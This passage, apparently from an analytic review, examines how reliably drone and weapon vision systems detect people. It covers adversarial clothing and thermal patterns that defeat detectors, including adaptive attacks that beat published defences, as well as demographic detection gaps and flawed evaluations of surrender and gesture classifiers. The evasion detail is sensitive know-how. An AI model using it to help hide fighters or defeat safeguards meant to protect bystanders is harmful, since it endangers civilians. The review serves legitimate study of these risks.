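Some of this work has an openly military purpose. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve "battlefield survivability", and most of the team works at China's National University of Defense Technology. The success of its thermal patterns depended heavily on the surroundings. A general-purpose version succeeded in 94% of cases indoors, 82% among vegetation and 53% in a city. A version optimised for vegetation succeeded in 91% of cases there but only 31% in the city. A soldier wearing that version could therefore lose most of the protection, without noticing, by walking out of a wood into a town.

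The researchers' solution is a pattern that changes with the scene. Their working prototype reached 82% among vegetation on its field setting and 56% in the city on its urban setting. The fixed patterns were more effective, reaching 91% and 80% in the environments they were designed for.

### Defences that worked on small patches

Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide the existing defences into four families. The first searches the image for suspicious regions, such as areas with unusually busy detail, and masks or smooths them before detection. The second limits unusually strong signals inside the model. The third, adversarial training, trains the model to classify altered images correctly. The fourth adds a specially computed frame to the image, meant to counteract the pattern.

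Researchers had mostly tested these defences on small square patches, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested one defence, FNC, on increasingly large ones. FNC limits strong signals inside the detector and should in principle work for patches of any size. At the usual patch size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53%, compared with 37.30% for the undefended one. A patch 1.5 times as wide, optimised against the defence, eliminated this advantage. On a person whose bounding box measures 170 by 60 centimetres, that patch would be 54 centimetres wide instead of 36.

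The larger patch had the same number of adjustable points, so its advantage came from covering more of the person. Clothing covers even more, which is a problem for defences that mask suspicious regions, because masking a whole outfit also removes most of the evidence that a person is there. The table shows attack success rates for three printed outfits, each optimised against different versions of Faster R-CNN. The last outfit was optimised jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC.

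| Defence in use | Outfit made for the undefended detector | Outfit made for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit made for three versions at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (filters busy regions) | 25.0% | 50.8% | 69.5% |
| LGS (smooths sharp changes) | 28.1% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| FNC (limits internal signals) | 95.3% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
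| NAPGuard (searches for patches) | 96.1% | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Adversarial training almost defeated the outfit designed without it in mind, but the outfit worked again once the designers took the training into account. Testers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence tested only against older patterns may look much stronger than it is. NAPGuard, a model trained to find patches, gave the same rates as no defence for every outfit, apparently because it had learned to find compact patches and did not detect patterned clothes as an attack.

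Defences did little better against thermal patterns. Adversarial training was again the most effective defence that Zhu, Huang and colleagues tried, but it only lowered the attack's success rate in simulation from 86.38% to 75.10%. One in ten of their training images was altered. Raising that share to two or three in ten lowered the detector's average precision on normal images by more than 10%. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested eight defences against their clothing for both cameras, and at least 70% of the attacks still succeeded.

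### A newer defence and its weak point

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct reply in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their software uses a wavelet transform, which separates an image into layers of detail from fine to coarse. Adversarial patterns tend to have unusually strong contrast in several layers, so the software blurs areas where the contrast exceeds a limit. An attacker could respond with a fainter pattern, so the researchers pass the blurred image to an adversarially trained detector, which resists small changes in brightness or colour.

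They tested the combination against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. The table shows the average precision of three detectors using this defence in simulation.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 94.8% | 64.7% |
| Patch on a board | 88.0% | 77.5% | 60.5% |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 62.0% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Repeating texture on clothes | 70.1% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
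| Camouflage-like texture on clothes | 54.6% | 31.8% | 53.1% |

With the new defence, Faster R-CNN averaged 68.69% across the four attacks, 21.73 percentage points better than with the best earlier defence. The camouflage-like texture still considerably reduced detection, and soldiers could wear it without looking odd.

The argument that no attack can get past both parts of the defence also has a gap. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that if a pattern changes every pixel only slightly, its contrast is also limited in every layer of detail. They then rely on the reverse, that a pattern with little contrast in every layer must change every pixel only slightly, which does not follow. For example, turning a white shirt uniformly black changes every pixel a great deal but adds no detail except at the edges. Broad patches of colour, as in camouflage, might exploit this gap, which might explain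 the low scores against the camouflage-like texture.

The study also reports an average precision of 100% on videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes. This is limited evidence for the defence, because the clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, and adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100% on the same videos. The defence also increased the processing time for each image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, a slowdown that would matter more on a small drone.

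Newer detectors may be harder to fool even without a defence. The simple patch that cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to 37% left RF-DETR, a more recent design, at 73%. Adding the wavelet step raised that to 89%. Zhang, Chang and colleagues did not report testing RF-DETR against whole outfits, which had impaired the older detectors much more than the patch did.

### Patterns against unknown detectors

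An army may capture an enemy drone and copy its detector, but often it will have to guess which model the enemy uses. A pattern's usefulness then depends on whether it also works on detectors other than the one it was optimised on, a property called transfer.

A pattern made for one detector often works poorly against others. The thermal clothing that Zhu, Huang and colleagues optimised for YOLOv9 succeeded against YOLOv8 in 50.1% of real-world images, but against DINO, which has a different design, in only 18.6%. When they optimised one outfit against three detectors together, the rates rose to 68.3% and 57.3%. The three did not include YOLOv8 or DINO, but they did include a close relative of each. The test therefore shows that the clothing can work against new detectors similar to those it was optimised for, but a detector with a new design could still detect the wearer.

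In simulation, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues found even larger differences. Patterns optimised against a single detector that merges colour and heat fooled a pair of separate YOLOv11 detectors at most 1% of the time. A pattern optimised against four systems at once fooled four others in 76% to 99% of cases. Real clothes would probably do worse, since they also fooled known detectors much less often than the simulated patterns did.

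Other results are also mixed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that patterns in camouflage colours lowered average precision on different YOLO models by a mean of about 0.37, compared with reference patterns. Chen and colleagues tested their thermal patch on several detectors in simulation, and it succeeded in 86% of cases against RetinaNet but only 24% against YOLOv8.

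A soldier therefore could not rely on such clothing to hide them from an unknown weapon, and the weapon's developers could not assume it would fail, especially if they had started from a public model that the enemy can download. Keeping the final model secret helps, but patterns optimised against several public models may still work on it.

### When hiding removes protection

Adversarial clothing mainly benefits fighters whom a weapon might otherwise target. But like other forms of concealment, it still hides its wearers after they stop fighting.

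Zhu, Huang and colleagues found that the thermal detector missed standing volunteers in 76.85% of images when the volunteers lifted their arms, compared with 81.06% when their arms hung down. Crossing the arms reduced the rate to 60.79%, because the arms covered part of the pattern. A soldier who raised both hands to surrender in such clothing would therefore probably remain undetected at close range. The researchers tested standing and sitting but not lying down, so the effect on a detector looking for the wounded is unknown.

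Civilians could face the same problem. Long and colleagues note that privacy advocates already wear adversarial patterns to avoid surveillance. If someone wearing such a pattern stood near a military target, a safeguard that halts strikes when it detects a bystander might miss them. The wearer, who only meant to avoid surveillance, would have no reason to expect this.

Developers can make a safeguard more sensitive by lowering its confidence threshold, but Chen and colleagues' general-purpose pattern still hid people in 94% of indoor images at a threshold of only 0.3. Developers could also make the system hold fire when it detects an adversarial pattern, since someone may be there. That would require software that reliably recognises patterned clothing, and NAPGuard did not.

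### Making a detector report something false

*DisPatch* (2025) distinguishes "hiding attacks", which make a detector miss an object, from "creating attacks", which make it report an object that is not there. If a safeguard stops every strike near people, a pattern that causes false detections of people could shield a tank or an ammunition store. Repeated false alarms might then lead operators to ignore the safeguard or switch it off, which would endanger real bystanders.

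There is less evidence for this kind of attack on systems that detect people. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) found that one type of patch could cause many false alarms as well as missed objects, but in radar images. Huang, Nie and colleagues saw some vehicles misclassified rather than missed.

The clearest measurements are of classifiers, which assign a label to a whole image. Zhang, Chang and colleagues placed a patch over 10% of each image to force a label of their choice. Even a classifier with adversarial training labelled about 84% of images "teddy bear" and about 68% "umbrella" when those were the targets. Blurring suspicious areas reduced these rates to less than 1% and about 13%. Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Athalye and others 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle.

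The turtle suggests that a pattern could do something more dangerous than hide a person: it could make a classifier label a harmless object as a weapon and so draw fire onto whoever carried the object. An enemy could place such objects among civilians. None of these studies tested this on a weapon's software, or tried to make a classifier label an unarmed person as armed. They show that an attacker can choose the false label a classifier gives, but not how often this would work on a battlefield despite distance, movement and a chain of separate models.

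## Does accuracy fall for people unlike those in the training data?

Even when nobody is trying to hide them, a detector can miss people who differ from those in its training images, a problem known as distribution shift. Many ready-made detectors are trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that come mostly from rich countries. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 82.5% of COCO's images come from North America and Europe, 3.0% from Africa and 0.4% from low-income economies. A weapon that used such a detector in Sudan would encounter people, clothes and streets that rarely appear in its training images.

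A model can make more errors on some groups of people than on others for three reasons. A group may be rare in the training data, so the model learns little about it. A group may look different to the sensor. Children, for example, fill fewer pixels, which would make them harder to detect even if the data were balanced. Or the people who labelled the images may have been prejudiced, so the model learns their mistakes as correct answers. Extra images of a group can make up for its rarity, but they can't restore missing pixels, and they reinforce a prejudice if the same people label them.

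### How an average hides a gap

Suppose a detector finds 97% of people in a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and 77% of people in the remaining 10%. Among 1,000 people, it misses 27 of the 900 in the majority and 23 of the 100 in the minority, so its overall recall is 95%. The minority accounts for nearly half of the misses, and the detector is almost eight times as likely to miss someone from the minority as someone from the majority.

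If an army then uses the same detector in a region where the proportions are reversed, recall for each group stays the same, but overall recall falls from the 95% the army would expect from tests at home to 0.1 × 97% + 0.9 × 77% = 79%.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors on street photographs and labelled the apparent age of 20,115 pedestrians. On average, the detectors missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children. Because only 3% of the pedestrians were children, the overall miss rate works out at 24.3%, barely above the rate for adults.

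### Skin tone and sex

Concern about skin tone dates to a 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They grouped pedestrians in street photographs by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from one (lightest skin) to six (darkest) (The Washington Times, 2019). Streetsblog California's *Study* (2020) reported that the detection systems were 4 to 10% less accurate for people with darker skin. The 2019 study used only one dataset and two general-purpose detectors.

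Li and colleagues used 8,311 images from four driving datasets, including the American dataset from the 2019 study. They left out people who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. The table shows the average share of each group that the eight detectors missed.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
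| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |

In the paper's final version, the skin-tone gap was not statistically significant, by day or by night. Three of the eight detectors did show a significant gap, but they missed lighter-skinned people more often. An earlier version had reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 7.52 percentage points. According to The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist*, that finding disappeared before publication, apparently because the researchers adopted a better image configuration.

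The same results suggest that where the training images came from may matter more than the skin tone of the people in them. Four of the detectors were pedestrian specialists, and *Beyond Overall Accuracy* describes three of these designs as trained on CityPersons, which Li and colleagues say comes from Germany. The specialists missed 38% of adults across all four datasets but more than half of the people in the American images with skin-tone labels. The general-purpose detectors missed fewer people in those images than elsewhere, so the images were not simply harder.

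Newer work also gives little support to a general skin-tone gap. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found no systematic difference by race or gender in how well a YOLO11 detector detected people. Xiang and colleagues paid people in 81 countries and territories to submit pictures, collecting 10,318 images of 1,981 people. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin on these images, but for people with lighter skin on FACET, an older benchmark of 32,000 images.

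Xiang and colleagues traced the contradiction to other differences between the pictures, such as how many people were lying down, hugging or partly hidden. When they compared only images in which most of the body was visible, Faster R-CNN showed no significant difference by skin tone. This is reassuring for people in clear view, but less so for a person half hidden by rubble, since most of the disparities came from images in which part of the body was out of sight.

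Lighting also complicates these comparisons, because it changes how dark a person's skin looks in a photograph. If annotators judge people in shadow to be darker-skinned, a detector that is less accurate in shadow will seem less accurate for people with dark skin. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) tried to limit this problem by asking three annotators to choose at least two neighbouring shades for each person from a ten-shade scale, and by recording the lighting separately.

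The evidence on women is less settled. All eight detectors missed more women than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. The Argument suggests this may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number. The agreement among detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight processed the same photographs. If the women happened to stand in darker places, every detector would have had more difficulty detecting them.

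### Children

The evidence of a gap between children and adults is much more consistent. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested the 24 best methods on a leading benchmark of the time, and all of them missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues found a significant gap in 30 of their 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The gap remained even in better detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate for adults, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children.

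Height is an obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. A 1.1-metre child 40 metres from a camera appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at about 62 metres. Li and colleagues showed that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so their results do not separate the effect of size from the effects of body proportions or rarity in the training data. If size explains the whole gap, a lens with more magnification would help more than training on extra pictures of children.

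These street results may not carry over to drones. A camera directly overhead barely captures a person's height, although children would still look smaller because their shoulders are narrower. Both studies tested systems on still images, so they do not show whether a tracker can follow children, who may change direction suddenly or crouch to play. The collection by Xiang and colleagues cannot fill these gaps because everyone in it is between 18 and 75.

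### Wheelchairs, canes and missing limbs

Most datasets label people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, if they include them at all. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, using a camera on a four-metre pole. They trained seven detectors on the footage to recognise nine categories of people. The best average precision was 72.2% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1% for pedestrians without a mobility aid, and 14.0% for people with canes.

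The detectors scored low on canes, but they often detected the person holding the cane and labelled them as a pedestrian without an aid, which this test counts as an error. This mistake would be harmless for a safeguard that halts strikes near any person, but it would matter for a system that has to interpret a person's behaviour, since someone leaning on a cane may be unable to raise both hands or move away quickly.

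Even the score for wheelchairs may overstate real-world accuracy. The volunteers were graduate students who took turns with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, all in one place on one day. Liu and colleagues therefore trained and tested the detectors on the same equipment in the same setting. A disabled person may sit differently from the students, use a home-made wheelchair or travel over rough ground.

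The dataset contains no crutches or prostheses, although both are common where mines and shelling have injured many people. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for hiding a part of the head. An absent leg might have a similar effect, but the study did not test this. *A wheelchair user crossed the street*, by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, mentions modelling and anecdotes of self-driving vehicles speeding up when they encountered a wheelchair user, but gives no error rate.

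Thin objects such as canes are also hard to identify from the air. If each pixel covers five centimetres of ground, a cane 2.5 centimetres thick is half a pixel wide. A hoe handle, a crutch and a rifle barrel would also be hard to tell apart. A classifier that has to name the object may rely on whatever often appeared with each label in its training data, such as the carrier's sex, clothes or surroundings.

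### When annotators presume that men are fighters

Suppose annotators label drone footage of 100 men of fighting age in a village, of whom 20 are fighters. They have no information about individuals and label every man as a fighter. A model trained on this footage learns to do the same. If the developers test it on new footage labelled by the same annotators, it can score 100% by matching their labels. Yet it would classify all 80 civilians in the village as fighters, a false positive rate of 100%.

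Ten times as much footage would not reduce that error, but would make the perfect score look better supported. Someone would need independent knowledge of who the men were to discover the error, for example from interviews after the fighting. The labels also reverse the presumption of civilian status.

Annotators' misreadings of local life can enter the data in the same way. A man digging beside a road at dusk may be clearing an irrigation ditch or burying a bomb, and an annotator who has never seen night-time irrigation is more likely to label him as burying a bomb. Someone unused to loose robes may think they are meant to hide weapons. A rule learned elsewhere that armed men are fighters will fail where herders carry rifles to protect their animals.

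Training labels can also come from past targeting decisions. If an army records everyone killed in a strike as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, and then trains a model on those records, the model learns from civilians mislabelled as fighters. Armies rarely publish their training labels, so outsiders cannot measure how common such errors are.

Public web data contains prejudiced associations on a large scale. Developers have trained many models on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Girrbach and colleagues used software to detect and label nearly 200 million people in it, and found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. Models absorb such patterns. Counts of how often each gender appeared with particular words predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two models trained on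 the collection. These findings do not measure how often a military classifier would mistake a Middle Eastern civilian for a fighter, but a classifier built from a model trained on web data may inherit the association with crime.

### Do vision-language models narrow the gaps?

A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so an analyst can ask it questions, such as what a man in a drone video is carrying. These models learn from far more varied pictures than a street dataset contains, so they might recognise unfamiliar clothes and tools better, although what they learn also depends on the captions.

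Xiang and colleagues asked one such model, BLIP-2, neutral questions such as what a person's occupation was, and some of its answers were "thief" or "drug dealer". When they asked what crime someone had committed, although the pictures showed no evidence of one, toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who used the pronoun "he". A leading question from an operator who already suspects someone could have a similar effect. BLIP-2 is now an old model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

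More recent models still respond to irrelevant cues. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) attached a photograph of a supposed user to unrelated requests, such as writing a story about an imaginary character. All 20 models tested changed their output according to the user's apparent sex and race. On a scale from 0 (no influence) to 100 (maximum influence), the influence of race on the stories ranged from 16.8 for GPT-5 to 27.8 for the largest InternVL3.5 model.

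Hirota and colleagues chose this indirect method because many models refuse direct questions about the people in a picture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100% of the questions from four earlier tests. A model that refuses may still have the prejudice. A military version would presumably have to answer questions about who someone is, so its developers would need to test it with the refusals removed.

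Such associations can also influence actions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language and vision-language models on whether a car should give way to a pedestrian. Human drivers are known to show racial and gender biases in this decision, and, as the title indicates, the models can reproduce them.

Making models larger does not reliably solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) reports tests of 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The tests measured each model's accuracy on the group of images it classified worst. In one test, UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object may both be misleading, for example when a pickup truck stands on a city street beside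 a traffic light.

The table shows how closely each factor was related to accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the models by that factor gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Test | Model size | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image recognition | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour, with sex as a misleading cue | 0.48 | 0.57 |
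| Car type, with two misleading cues | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger ones were 2.6 percentage points more accurate at ordinary recognition but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group of UrbanCars. The 4.2-point drop is an average of mixed results, with accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. The choice of data made a clearer difference. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, although the models also differed in design.

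UrbanCars tests a problem like that of a farmer holding a long tool beside a military vehicle, where the surroundings can lead a model to the wrong answer. But its images are artificial composites of cars, and the models tested on it are much smaller than the leading chat models. Neither this study nor the one by Hirota and colleagues measured whether vision-language models detect people more evenly across groups, so they give no reason to assume that a larger model will miss fewer children or wheelchair users.

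### What the remedies fix

More data helps most when a group has a shape that the model has not learned. Kramer and colleagues trained detectors without any images of people lying down, and those detectors scored almost zero on them. Leaving out an ethnic group can matter far less, because faces share a layout that a detector can learn from other groups. When *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) removed Asian faces from a face detector's training data, the detector still found 92.0% of them. It found only 85.7% of Black faces, which had remained in the data, so the lower recall must have had some cause other than complete absence from training.

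Balancing the training data can reduce a gap in accuracy without closing it. In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), further training a face detector on a set balanced by skin tone cut the difference in its accuracy from 8.44% to 5.60%. The difference between men and women persisted.

Further training can also narrow one gap while widening another. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* trained a general YOLOv12 detector further on street pedestrians and tested it on 194,909 people in European cities. At a strict confidence threshold, the extra miss rate for people standing with their legs together fell from 12.6 to 6.8 percentage points. But the extra miss rate for people seen from the side, compared with people seen from behind, rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Developers therefore have to check every group again after further training, even those that had no problem before.

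Cost limits how much data anyone can collect responsibly. Xiang and colleagues spent about $760,000 on their 10,318 images, including legal and quality checks but not the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The images are meant for testing, and training would require far more. Gathering consent and reliable labels would be even harder in a region at war.

A cheaper method is reweighting, in which the developer counts errors on a rare group more heavily during training, so that the model cannot score well while performing badly on that group. If a group makes up 10% of the examples, giving each of its errors nine times the normal weight makes the group count as much as everyone else together. But reweighting adds no new examples, so a model trained on only 100 pictures of wheelchair users may memorise them instead of learning what wheelchairs have in common. Heavier weights also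 amplify the effect of any wrong labels in the group. None of the detector studies above tested reweighting, so they do not show how much it would help.

Different sensors can remove some causes of lower accuracy. As The Argument points out, laser scanners and radar do not register skin colour, though a child is still a smaller object for both to detect. Correcting wrong labels requires reviewers who know the region and information about what the people in the footage were really doing.

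Reporting scores separately for each group shows a buyer where these errors are but doesn't fix them. This works only if the test includes enough people in each group. Li and colleagues' night-time figure for children is based on only 71 children, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Xiang and colleagues found the largest gaps in groups defined by several traits at once, such as age, ancestry and skin tone, but the median such group in their collection had only nine images.

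The group labels can be unreliable too. When two people judged the apparent race of individuals for Girrbach and colleagues, their agreement score was only 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They often disagreed about who looked Middle Eastern, White or Latino. If a report for a war in the Middle East relied on such judgements, it could put many people in the wrong group and understate a real gap. Age and wheelchair use are easier to record, and the existing evidence of a gap for children is strong enough to make a separate score for them essential.

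## How well can machines tell what a person is doing?

Even a detector that finds every soldier in view cannot tell who is aiming a weapon and who is surrendering. That requires a behaviour classifier, which gives each person one label from a list its developers fixed before training. Some researchers report accuracy above 90%, but they mostly filmed people at close range with an almost level camera, and some tested the classifier on people who also appeared in its training data.

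### From joints to a label

One approach starts from the body's joints. Perera, Law and Chahl (2019), in *UAV-GESTURE*, filmed people signalling to a drone and used software to estimate where each joint was in every frame. They used these positions to calculate the distances and angles between joints and how the joints moved, and added image features from around the hands and body. They summarised each clip, whatever its length, by keeping only the lowest and highest value of each feature.

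This summary omits most of the information about the order of events. If one of the numbers is the height of the wrists relative to the shoulders, it reaches the same low and high points whether a soldier puts down a rifle and then raises both arms, or raises both arms and then reaches for a rifle. The speeds of the two movements may be similar too.

Other classifiers skip the stick figure and learn patterns of movement directly from the pixels, processing a short stack of video frames as one block. A stick figure leaves out clothing and background, which could mislead a classifier, but it also leaves out any rifle the person is holding. In one comparison in *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025), a classifier reached 83.0% accuracy when given joint positions in the image and 86.1% when given richer features of the body.

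Both kinds of classifier usually finish in the same way. The network gives every label k a raw score zₖ and converts the scores into shares:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a soldier raises both hands, and the raw scores are 2 for "hands raised", 1 for "waving" and 0 for "throwing". The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If the developers had left "hands raised" off the list, "waving" would get 73% and "throwing" 27% for the same video. The shares always add up to 100%, so a classifier can give a wrong label a high share because the right one is missing. Some developers add a "no gesture" label, but it helps only if its training images cover enough of the other things people do.

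### One surrender, step by step

When a drone films a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands, the software must complete six steps to recognise what the soldier is doing, and each can fail.

1. The soldier stands holding the rifle. The software must find both the person and the weapon. If it misses the rifle now, it cannot later register that the soldier has let go of it.
2. The soldier bends down. A detector that learned mostly from upright people may lose the soldier for several frames, and the tracker must then recognise that the same person has reappeared. Ahmad and colleagues had this problem when filming cadets, whose identities got mixed up when they overlapped, swapped places or left the picture. In a group, such a mix-up could credit one soldier's raised hands to another who is still armed.
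3. The rifle leaves the soldier's hands. The software must distinguish a rifle on the ground from one that the soldier's body hides.
4. Both arms go up. The pose estimator must place the wrists above the shoulders, despite the motion blur, vibration and low resolution that Perera and colleagues list as common problems in drone video.
5. The classifier labels the clip. If the whole sequence takes five seconds and the clip covers only two, it may show the rifle or the raised hands, but not both.
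6. The soldier stands still and waits. A designer may require several matching labels in a row before the system acts, so that one stray label has no effect. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives three correct labels in a row only 51% of the time.

Tests can make the fifth step easier than it would be in a battle. In *UAV-GESTURE*, each person repeated a gesture five to ten times per clip, and the clips lasted 12.5 seconds on average. A surrendering soldier may raise both hands only once and might have less than 12 seconds to be recognised.

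### Scores from the air

Perera and colleagues reached 91.9% accuracy on 13 gestures taken from general signals for handling aircraft and helicopters. Their drone hovered low in front of each person, on a road through a wheat field. They chose this view because, from directly overhead, a person's head and shoulders look large and hide most of the body.

An arm stretched straight up looks shorter the more steeply the camera looks down. Its apparent length is its true length multiplied by the cosine of the camera's angle below the horizontal. If each pixel covers five centimetres, a 70-centimetre arm is about 13 pixels long at 20 degrees, 10 at 45 degrees and 2 at 80 degrees. From directly overhead, the arm appears as a dot beside the head.

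Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-OVO*, measured how much this matters for a much longer list of 155 actions. They trained classifiers on drone videos shot with the camera tilted at most 30 degrees below horizontal. They then tested them on 3,100 videos from the same range of angles and 3,100 shot at more than 40 degrees below horizontal, with equal numbers of each action in both sets. The table shows five of the classifiers and the share of videos each labelled correctly.

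| Classifier | Up to 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|
| X3D-M | 68.45% | 25.45% |
| ViViM | 66.60% | 28.56% |
| MViTv2-B | 66.45% | 33.94% |
| FAR (designed for aerial video) | 54.55% | 13.42% |
| LATER (the researchers' own method) | 67.06% | 35.55% |

X3D-M, the most accurate classifier at low angles, lost more than 60% of its accuracy at steep ones, so a buyer could not use the first score to predict the second. LATER is meant to correct for the new viewpoint by shifting the features of incoming videos towards those of the training videos. At steep angles, it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than MViTv2-B. A different setting raised LATER's accuracy at steep angles to 38% but lowered it by almost five points at low angles.

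Camera angle may not explain the whole drop. Xia and colleagues had too few steep videos, so they recorded 967 more with another drone and took 14 from the web. Almost a third of the steep test set therefore also differs in equipment and background. Choosing among 155 actions is also harder than telling raised hands from lowered ones. But a drone above a trench would often look down at more than 40 degrees, so the results give good reason to doubt any score obtained only with a level camera.

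There is much less evidence on wounded people. Ahmad and colleagues trained a classifier on their videos of cadets, with six labels: arm injury, head injury, limping, collapsing, crawling and running. It was 71.4% accurate with drone video alone and 85.7% accurate when data from the chest sensors was added.

These percentages equal five sevenths and six sevenths, and nearly all the study's other scores are also multiples of one seventh. The test set may therefore have contained as few as seven clips, which would make the improvement a single clip. The researchers' own classifier showed the improvement only after they altered the sensor data for arm injuries, head injuries and collapses to resemble data from real patients with matching conditions. If they altered the test data too, the alterations would partly reveal the right answers.

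The choice of labels is a bigger concern for protecting the wounded. Ahmad and colleagues counted crawling as an "uninjured" activity, which makes sense for soldiers moving under fire. But a soldier with a shattered leg may also crawl, and a classifier using these labels would classify that soldier as uninjured.

### Tested on familiar people

A classifier may learn how particular people move, dress and hold their arms instead of what a gesture has in common across people. If the same people appear in the test, this mistake raises the score. The test is valid only if the developers keep everyone in it out of the training data.

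Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examines a system that recognises ten rescue gestures from a drone. Liu and Szirányi reported in 2021 that it was more than 99% accurate. Their data came from only six people, and they used a random 90% of it for training and the other 10% for testing. Testing only on people outside the training data would have required setting aside all the data from at least one person, or about 17% of the total if everyone contributed equally. The test data must therefore have included people from the training data.

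Varga concludes that the video frames were probably all mixed together before being divided into training and test sets. At 25 frames per second, neighbouring frames are only 40 milliseconds apart, so they are almost identical. If a random 90% of frames go into the training set, there is a 99% chance that it contains at least one of a test frame's two neighbours. The classifier could therefore score well by matching test frames to near-copies it was trained on.

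The published learning curves fit this explanation, because the system did slightly better on the test data than on the training data. Varga also ran the curves through three language models, and all three flagged a possible leak. This adds little, since the prompt asked for signs of one. Varga did not retrain the system with different people in the training and test data, so its accuracy on new people remains unknown.

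Foteinos, Angelidis and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *FR-GESTURE*, testing models both on people they had been trained on and on someone new. They photographed seven people from one to seven metres away, making 12 gestures for controlling a rescue robot. In one test they divided the pictures at random. In the other they trained on five people, used a sixth to choose the best version of each model and tested on the seventh. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

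| Model | Familiar people | One unfamiliar person |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.42% | 87.73% |
| ResNet-18 | 92.46% | 65.67% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 90.87% | 39.68% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.07% | 52.18% |

All four models score at least 90% on familiar people, so a developer who ran only that test would see little difference between them. On the unfamiliar person, the best model scores more than twice as high as the worst. ResNeXt-50 scores slightly higher than ResNet-50 on familiar people but much lower on the unfamiliar person.

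Testing on only one stranger makes the result uncertain. ResNet-18 scored 88.88% on the sixth person and 65.67% on the seventh. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the version that did best on that person, but such a wide gap still suggests that a different seventh person could have changed the results considerably. All seven were white, were students or others at a university, and wore casual clothes. Only two were women. Foteinos and colleagues warn that gloves, helmets and masks could make the gestures harder to recognise.

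Larger datasets allow a better test, on people who were not in the training data. UAV-Human, the source of most of the videos that Xia and colleagues used, has 119 people, and *Heatmap Pooling Network* reports that the dataset's standard tests use 89 of them for training and the other 30 for testing. In a smaller dataset, Perera and colleagues counted two participants who came on both recording days as four actors, because their clothes and surroundings had changed. A test that split this dataset by "actor" could therefore still include people from the training data.

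This kind of error is also common outside gesture research. Varga cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leaks between training and test data affecting at least 294 papers across 17 fields. For a weapon, only the score on people absent from the training data matters, because its developers will rarely have filmed the soldiers it encounters.

### What raised hands can mean

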